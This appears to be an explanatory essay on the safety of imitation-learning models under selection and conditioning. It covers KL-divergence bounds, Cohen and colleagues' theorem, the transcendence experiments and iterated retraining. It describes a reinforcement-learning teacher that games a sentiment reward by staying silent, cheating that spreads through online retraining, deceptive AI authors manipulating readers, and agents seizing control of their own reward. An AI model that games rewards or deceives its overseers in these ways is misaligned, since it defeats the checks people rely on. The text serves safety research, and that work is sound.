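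Many of the other sources are harmless. Jermyn's prompt about Alice, who has solved 47 open problems, specifies the text but not its source. Novelists, cranks and pranksters write such text far more often than geniuses do, so the likeliest continuation is human, safe and useless. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar point about an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligent machine. The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story will describe the takeover only in outline. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model may treat a very unlikely observation as a prompt that somebody wrote to get an answer, and extend the prompt.

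A real test rules out the cranks and novelists. If we sample until a proof checker accepts a proof, their attempts fail, and the remaining possible sources are lucky people and anything capable that isn't a person.

### A strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022

Of the capable sources a model might imitate, Hubinger and colleagues worry most about another AI. They compare asking a predictive model for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990, exceptional people had most likely played such a game. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a chess program. The most likely source of the requested game would therefore have changed even if human play had stayed the same.

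This is harmless for chess. But if we ask for a complete solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a deceptive AI writing to manipulate its readers may be a more likely explanation for the document than a sudden human success. This can be dangerous even if the predictive model is not very capable itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and following that researcher's advice would be unwise. The danger also doesn't require any training data written by such a system, as long as the model assigns some probability to the system's existence.

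Suppose the model gives probability w to a malign superintelligence that already exists and can fake any evidence. This limits how improbable a request can safely be. Such a system could make the world match whatever we condition on, so if it exists, the condition has a probability of about 1. If we condition on something less probable than w, the model will therefore usually return the malign system's output. This is the mixture calculation with a success rate of 1, and it gives a safe limit of log(1/w) nats. The limit is 13.8 nats if w is one in a million and 4.6 nats if w is 1%.

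Adding details to the prompt cannot get around the limit. For example, we could condition on a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories, which would make *new* AI systems less likely. But an existing system could fake the reports of the disaster, and conditioning on the disaster uses up some of the nats. Feeding one answer into the next request doesn't help either, because a year of research that appears overnight is less likely than a year of research that takes a year. Hubinger and colleagues think it is more promising to split a problem into separate requests, each of which is fairly probable. Even then, if each request independently has a small chance of returning a malign system's output, repeated requests will eventually return one.

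They also consider training only on data from before AI text became common, which would lower w but give up a lot of useful data. A developer could also ask for less by testing increasingly improbable conditions and stopping when performance no longer improves, since going further adds risk without benefit. They conclude that careful conditioning might safely reach the best that any conceivable human society could produce, but essentially nothing beyond it.

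The argument is sound for an ideal predictor, but it doesn't give the value of w. In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, someone asked the commenter who feared deceptive histories why a model trained on an enormous amount of real text would assign those histories a higher probability than ones in which people simply did something odd. The answer depends on the model and the request.

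### How much weight do models give to AI authors?

Hubinger and colleagues gave one suggestive example in 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI. When prompted for the author at the end of the article, it gave "an AI writer", but when prompted at the start, it gave the name Sophia. They note that training to follow instructions may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

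AI text has since become a large part of the web, a main source of training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages and correcting for the detectors' errors. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Training only on well-connected websites would reduce the share of AI text but not eliminate it, since the share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central.

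The weight on AI authors is therefore probably far more than one in a million, unless developers filter their data extremely well. But most AI-written pages are ordinary, and many contain a person's ideas in edited form. The weight on an AI author that could achieve a superhuman result, or would try to deceive anyone, must be much smaller.

The best models can also tell who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from a single document if a person or an AI had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

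Desai and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the chess comparison. They changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, which should make an AI author more plausible. Three leading models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either who wrote the prose or who had the ideas, no more than when given the same prompt again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, switched 29 of its verdicts on the ideas from human to AI and one from AI to human. The date probably matters little when a model has a whole document to judge by. It could matter more in a short prompt that only describes an extraordinary result.

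A model can internally distinguish AI-written text from human-written text and still misjudge it when asked. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied six open-weight models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. When told how common AI texts were, the models without post-training adjusted their answers less than Bayes' rule requires, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted more than it requires.

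A real imitator may therefore switch sources more gradually than the table suggests, or at a different point. Neither study tested how models continue texts about nearly impossible achievements, so they don't show how much weight dangerous sources get in that case.

Post-training might itself select among sources. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the model's safety depends on which character post-training brings out, and that character may not be any of the people who supplied demonstrations.

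### Training limits the wrong divergence

Imitation training rewards a model for giving high probability to what people did. In effect, it minimizes KL(human‖imitator), which is an average over human behavior. In the mixture above, the imitator gives every human behavior at least 0.999999 times its true probability, so this divergence is at most about a millionth of a nat, and removing the other source would barely reduce the training loss.

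Safety requires a limit on the divergence in the other direction, KL(selected system‖human), which averages over what the system does. For the one-in-a-trillion result, this divergence is at least 27.6 nats, and it is infinite if the system sometimes does things that people never do.

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for KL divergence from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is not enough to keep the new system close to human behavior. Suppose people never press a certain button, while the imitator presses it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as they do. KL(human‖imitator) is then only 0.01 nats. If the new system behaves exactly like the imitator, KL(system‖imitator) is zero but KL(system‖human) is infinite. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence can be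 small between people and the imitator, and between the system and the imitator, yet large between the system and people.

They also show that switching from KL to total variation distance, another common measure, would make things worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the imitator is perfect. A limit on KL at least ensures that actions that are impossible for the imitator stay impossible.

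### A maximizer close to the imitator

Theorem 1, the main result of Cohen and colleagues, concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program able to predict human actions. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count for more. The imitator then raises the weights of programs that predicted the data well and takes a weighted average of the programs' predictions. No real computer can exactly carry out this method, called *Solomonoff induction*.

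Let E be an event that has never happened before but takes few bits to describe. The proof constructs a policy that comes as close as we like to the best possible score after E, yet has a small KL divergence from the imitator:

1. Take any program that predicts human actions. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with a score above some target and follows it.
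2. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the score, the event, a number that sets the target, and a fixed amount of code for the search. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the original and the variant make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. This holds for every program. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that now maximize the score.
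5. The imitator thus gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximizer gives it. The maximizer's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

The proof doesn't depend on the demonstrators' character, so it holds even if they would never do anything like what the maximizer does. The result also applies to conditioning, because the mixture calculation works with a weight of 2^(−Δ) on the maximizer. If Δ were 20 bits, that weight would be about one in a million.

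More training data hardly helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, some future date always has a short description. An agent can also wait for such an event without using any of its KL budget, by imitating people faithfully until it happens.

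How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But a hundred characters of ordinary code is 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the 22.8 nats needed to select the best living person. The theorem therefore seems more relevant to an agent with a budget for its whole lifetime than to a single selected answer. If the agent takes a million actions, 555 nats comes to about 0.0006 nats per action.

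The theorem also matters for safety only if near-maximal scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues expect them to be for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward, but this isn't true of every way of scoring behavior.

### The silent teacher

Neural networks don't weigh programs by their length, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real imitator also assigns fairly high probability to simple, inhuman behavior. They used Mixtral, a language model without post-training, to play a student in a written conversation. An agent played the teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on a small sentiment model's score of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

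The agent started from Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would write and was limited to a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence but kept the student quiet less reliably.

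The reward went up, but the teaching got worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. Doubling the length of the conversations under the same total budget left empty turns about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. A small average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance about a long conversation.

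A budget of 10 nats corresponds to selecting about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the true divergence from people exceeds the measured one. But they are guessing about Mixtral's training data, which may well contain many damaged transcripts with blank turns. If it does, the experiment would still illustrate the mixture problem, because damaged transcripts are a source other than human teachers.

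The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing behavior in general is simple enough to incur only a small penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a *pessimistic* one. It keeps a set of the most plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than averaging the predictions of many models. Suppose the set contains two models of a driver. One gives braking a probability of 90% and accelerating 10%, and the other gives them 70% and 30%. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 70% and accelerates with probability 10%, and the human driver decides what to do in the remaining 20% of cases.

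If the correct model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Rarity measured against the imitator can be too high but never too low. In the mixture example, the one-in-a-trillion result would have a measured rarity of at least 27.6 nats, and the imitator would give zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes.

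The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which studies an imitator that learns while acting in a world that never resets. The paper proves a limit on how likely an event can become under the imitator if it would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. It also proves that requests for help become rare. The cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of a request can exceed any fixed level, such as 1%, only finitely often.

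This approach requires a person to remain available, perhaps at inconvenient moments. Ensuring with confidence that the set includes the correct model may require keeping a great many models, and each additional one can only lower the probabilities and increase the requests for help. Plausible models disagree most in unprecedented situations, which are also where a strongly superhuman system would be most useful.

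Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation either. One could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might share a blind spot. They expect their method to allow decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

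### Is a good imitator safe without selection?

Cohen and Hutter argue in a 2025 *AI Magazine* essay that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans terribly, and training pushes strongly against that. A draft of the essay was online by April 2024, before the paper with Theorem 1, which they also co-wrote.

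*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that an imitator that prefers simple explanations may learn to plan, because human decisions come from a planning process. In the version of this argument that Cohen and Hutter reject, the imitator then pursues a goal optimally, because optimal planning is simpler to describe than human planning. They reply that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and people plainly don't plan by first taking over the world. A model that predicts human behavior in most situations and optimal behavior in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

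But the proof of Theorem 1 uses such a cumbersome model, which acts like a human until E and optimally afterwards. This is compatible with the essay's position because the model's extra complexity makes its weight small but not zero. The two differ in whether anything searches the imitator's outputs for high scores. The essay considers an imitator that acts on its own predictions, so a model with a tiny weight rarely matters. In Theorem 1, an optimizer can raise that weight close to 1, and strong conditioning can do the same.

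The essay's argument is also weaker in situations that no demonstrator has faced. Nobody has ever had the chance to take total control of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what people would do if they could. An imitator would have to extrapolate from the behavior of people with far less power, and different extrapolations could fit that behavior equally well.

Even without selection, if each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing on the other source, a system that handles a billion requests will do so about a thousand times. Most of those outputs may be harmless when the requests are ordinary. But if people can fulfill a request only once in a trillion attempts, 14.5 nats of selection would make almost every accepted output come from the other source.

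## Can an imitator exceed its demonstrators without selecting rare events?

An imitator can exceed its demonstrators by making fewer mistakes than they do, combining what different people know, or doing more work than any of them has time for. Developers can also retrain it on its own best outputs or have a machine check what it produces. Some of these methods don't require selecting rare events, while others spread the selection over many small steps, where it is easy to overlook.

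### Averaging out errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chess games between weak players on the website Lichess and got play well above the level of any of those players. The three networks learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each learned to continue the written record of a game, without seeing the board, the rules or the ratings.

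A low sampling *temperature* makes a model favor its most likely outputs, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%. The third network did no better than its demonstrators.

*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a blog post about the paper, describes a beginner playing chess in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players. They all shout suggestions on every move, and the beginner plays the loudest suggestion. Each of them blunders now and then, but it is rare for most of them to make the same blunder at once.

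The paper proves that an exact imitator cannot beat the best demonstrator at normal temperature, because its average score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature far enough lets it beat the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most likely output would. Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise choose at random among 30 legal moves. Each player finds the best move 13% of the time, and so does an exact imitator. But in every position the imitator gives the best move a probability of 13% and every other move 3%, so it would always find the best move if it always played its most likely one.

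If the nine players who don't know the position all fall for the same trap, the network will make the same mistake every time. The method therefore needs demonstrators who make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that people's moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes slips.

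That may be why the third network failed to improve, or 1500 may be about as high as a network of this size can get without being given the board position. All three networks ended up near that level. A network also lost any game in which five tries produced no legal move.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in some. The share of moves that matched the chess engine Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

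*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on invented facts. It simulated 100 experts who each believed the truth about 20% of the facts and a randomly chosen falsehood about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing gave the right answer more than 80% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

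This kind of averaging removes mistakes but adds no new ideas. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise. Averaging could still make an imitator far more reliable than any human, provided that the best experts rarely make the same errors.

### A rare game made of ordinary moves

Always choosing the likeliest move is a large departure from human play when measured in nats. Suppose half of all players choose the same move in every position. Always choosing that move is a departure of 0.69 nats per move. The network in the experiments made about 38 moves per game, so the total for a game is 26 nats, more than selecting the best living person requires. The density-ratio cap is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. If the base rate of catastrophe is one in a billion, the inherited upper bound on its probability is about 275, which guarantees nothing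 because no probability exceeds 1.

Yet such a game does not look strange. Any particular game is improbable, and a typical human game is even less probable than this one. In the chess experiments by Jacob and colleagues, the imitator assigned people's moves an average negative log probability of 1.44 nats, which adds up to about 55 nats over 38 moves.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the risk. An action with a probability of one in a billion is never the likeliest, so a system that always takes the likeliest action will never take it. In situations like those in the data, the risk from any single rare action therefore falls to zero, while the bound allows it to rise to 100%. But the system will always repeat a bad habit that is common enough to be the likeliest action. If 60% of drivers speed on a certain road, the system will always speed there.

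Actions that are each common can combine into a rare and dangerous sequence when harm builds up over many of them. Even after ten hours at the wheel, drivers most often keep driving in any given minute, so someone who always did the most common thing would never stop to rest.

### Combining what different people know

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator can beat people. The last column of the table adds how rare a human behavior each one requires.

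| Mechanism | How the imitator does better | Rarity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It answers consistently, while people's answers vary | Small for each answer, but it adds up |
| Specialization | It answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist | None for a single answer |
| Interpolation | It combines facts that different people know | Possibly infinite, if nobody would give the answer |
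| Priors | It finds patterns in people's records that they missed | Possibly infinite, for the same reason |
| Tacit knowledge | It learns what people judge to be good, and a search then finds outputs they would rate highly | The cost of the search |

An imitator can specialize without selecting rare events because the distribution of human behavior depends on the situation. The people who write about water are mostly hydrologists, so an ordinary answer to a question about water is an expert one. No single person could answer every question this well, but each answer is one that some person would readily give.

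This works only if people mostly write about what they know. Cunningham notes that an imitator will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Abreu and colleagues prove a version of the condition for two experts, in which the one who is better on a topic must also tend to write more about it.

Noise and specialization can make an imitator better overall than the best individual. But according to Cunningham, an imitator needs one of the other three mechanisms to do better on each question than the person who answers that question best.

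To illustrate interpolation, suppose two diners know that a three-course meal costs $30. One also knows that it costs $24 without the soup, and the other that it costs $25 without the dessert. Together they can work out that the soup costs $6 and the dessert $5, which leaves $19 for the main course. Neither can work out the main course's price alone. Abreu and colleagues study a similar task, in which each question requires two linked facts that no single expert knows. They argue that a model can answer such questions if learning how facts combine is simpler than memorizing every combination.

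The inherited guarantee is weak here even without selection, because people's good record partly reflects what each of them doesn't know. If one chemist knows the first half of a dangerous recipe and another knows the second half, neither can carry it out, so the base rate in their records is zero. An imitator of both may still be able to write the whole recipe.

An imitator with better priors could find cycles in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that the wording of the prompt would matter. The model should answer as a person would if asked where Venus will be on June 16, but it might use the true pattern if asked to complete a record of where observers *saw* it that day. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

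Using people's tacit knowledge to exceed them still requires selecting rare outputs. People can recognize a good summary more easily than they can write one, so a model of their judgments is useful for scoring summaries. Cunningham cites a system trained on such judgments whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may have had different goals. Finding the text with the highest predicted rating means searching for rare outputs, which has the usual drawbacks, including errors in the score.

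### More work of ordinary quality

An imitator that works at an ordinary human level can get more done than its demonstrators by running as thousands of copies, day and night, without needing any rare outputs. The risk grows only with the amount of work. If one task in a billion ends in catastrophe, a million tasks lead to 0.001 catastrophes on average.

If we kept only the best of the million outputs, the upper bound on the risk would also be 0.001. Using all of them gets far more work done for the same bound, although the actual risk of best-of-n may be much lower.

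The million copies are also in a situation that no demonstrator has faced. People behave well at work partly because they have colleagues who think differently and may object. Identical copies share blind spots, so a plan that one accepts will probably seem fine to the others.

Running more copies of an imitator doesn't always produce better work. If one attempt in a million proves a theorem, a million copies will probably find a proof, but picking it out takes 13.8 nats of selection. If the copies divide the proof into steps and check each one before going on, they need far fewer attempts, but selecting at every step does not reduce the total nats of selection.

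But researchers also try one idea after another and keep what works. If a tenth of human teams would finish the proof in five years, then selecting a successful five-year project requires only 2.3 nats. The amount of selection needed depends on whether the human distribution describes single attempts or whole projects. The 2.3-nat figure applies only if the imitator can reproduce the entire project, including what the team learned along the way.

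*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a model cannot learn by imitation to keep learning as people do. People's brains change as they learn, but a model's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce months of learning using only its temporary internal activity. In the comments, the author proposes training a model on data with all linear algebra removed and then giving it textbooks on the subject. The author predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and a network has only a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it writes the next word.

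A commenter replied that the model can write notes to itself, so that later steps start from its earlier conclusions. The author answered that notes just add to the textbook, which the model must again make sense of from scratch. The commenter is right that notes remove the strict limit on the number of reasoning steps. But the thought experiment can't settle whether a model can learn to write good enough notes, and nobody has run the actual experiment.

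The author accepts that some method of updating the weights might work, but points out that the model would then be learning from that method and not from imitation. This matters for safety because Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe relies on training that pushes the model towards human behavior. Their argument doesn't cover a model that a different process keeps changing after that training.

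### Retraining on selected outputs

A developer can also let an imitator produce many outputs, train it on the best 1%, and repeat. Each round adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence from the original imitator and multiplies the density-ratio cap by 100. The table assumes that every round copies the selected outputs exactly, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the original base rate of catastrophe is one in a billion.

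| Rounds | Total rarity cost, nats | Lowest surviving score, standard deviations | Density-ratio cap | Bound on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 5.6 | 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 10 billion | Vacuous |
| 10 | 46.1 | 9.3 | 10²⁰ | Vacuous |

After ten rounds, a behavior can be 10²⁰ times as likely as among the original humans, even if no round multiplied its probability by more than 100. Someone who compares each model only with its predecessor will see ten mild changes, so it is better to keep the original imitator and compare every later model with it.

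Retraining makes this much selection practical. Ten rounds of 100,000 outputs require a million samples, while brute-force sampling would require about 10²⁰. But the 1,000 outputs that survive the first round almost certainly include nothing as good as the tenth round requires, so later progress depends on how the network generalizes from its best examples. It may generalize to things no human would ever do, in which case the cap of 10²⁰ does not apply.

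Testing between rounds can replace part of the lost guarantee. If 300,000 outputs contain no catastrophe, the rule of three puts the base rate below one in 100,000, so the next round can raise it to at most one in 1,000. The assurance then comes from the latest test rather than the demonstrators, and it covers only harms the test would detect.

### The proposal for online generative modeling

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests a version of this for agents. The model first learns from human demonstrations, as a decision transformer does, then acts for itself, and its episodes are added to the training data. Marks proposed always asking the model for a reward at the 95th percentile of past episodes, so the target rises as performance improves. The demonstrators have to be safe but don't have to be skilled. Marks thought people could provide safe demonstrations of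 tending a kitchen or running a company, but was less sure about managing a power grid.

Marks expected new behavior to appear slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. Marks also warned that, after enough time, the model could come to treat breaking vases or deceiving people as both normal and rewarding. One suggested remedy is to keep a fixed share of the training data human, perhaps half.

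In the comments, Marks considered a model with a memory of 10,000 episodes that happens to find a way to cheat and gets a huge reward. The cheating episode is one of the 500 in the top 5%. A model that always cheated would mispredict the other 499, so Marks concluded that cheating would spread gradually.

However, "gradually" may mean only a few rounds. An exact imitator of the top 5% would cheat in one episode in 500. If its new episodes replace the old memory and cheating always scores highest, the share of episodes with cheating grows 20-fold each round, from 0.2% to 4%, 80% and then 100%. If half the memory always consists of human episodes, the share grows 10-fold each round, from 0.2% to 2%, 20% and then 100%. Keeping half the data human therefore barely slows the growth of cheating in this worst case.

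If 4% of episodes involve cheating, someone who reviews 100 episodes has a 98% chance of seeing at least one case of it, so there is still a chance to step in. But this works only if the reviewer can recognize cheating, which is least likely when it involves deception.

Another commenter doubted that the change would be gradual. If scores had always been near 100 and one episode scored 10,000, the model might start to predict that much higher scores were common and switch its behavior at once. Marks replied that the target comes from recorded episodes, not from the model's predictions about possible scores, and that the model learns to reproduce the behavior in past episodes with that reward. This is correct for an exact imitator, but a real network may generalize a lot from one striking episode. Marks suggested experiments to see how abruptly bad behavior appears.

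### Exact checking

A *formal proof* is written in a language so precise that a program can verify every step. Selecting proofs by this check introduces no scoring error, so any proof that passes proves the stated theorem, however rare it is.

The checker has to be extremely reliable when valid proofs are rare. Suppose an imitator produces a valid proof once in 10¹² attempts, and once in 10¹⁰ attempts produces an invalid one that exploits a bug in the checker. Then about 99% of the proofs the checker accepts will be invalid. A mistake in the theorem's formal statement has a similar effect if it makes the theorem easier to prove.

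Even with a perfect checker, the probability of harmful outputs that pass is still divided by p. The checker guarantees only that a program meets its formal specification, so a program that leaks its users' data can pass if the specification doesn't forbid that.

Proofs have an advantage here, because users often need to know only that the theorem is true. If the system discards the proof and reports only that the check succeeded, nothing hidden in the proof can mislead anyone. The remaining dangers are bugs in the checker and theorems that are harmful to know, such as one that reveals how to break a widely used cipher. This protection comes from restricting what leaves the system, so it works whether or not the prover resembles a human.

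AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but this does not show how far conditioning an imitator can go. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2025 that all leading language models were already reinforcement learning agents, so the systems behind the 2026 results had almost certainly been trained well beyond imitation.
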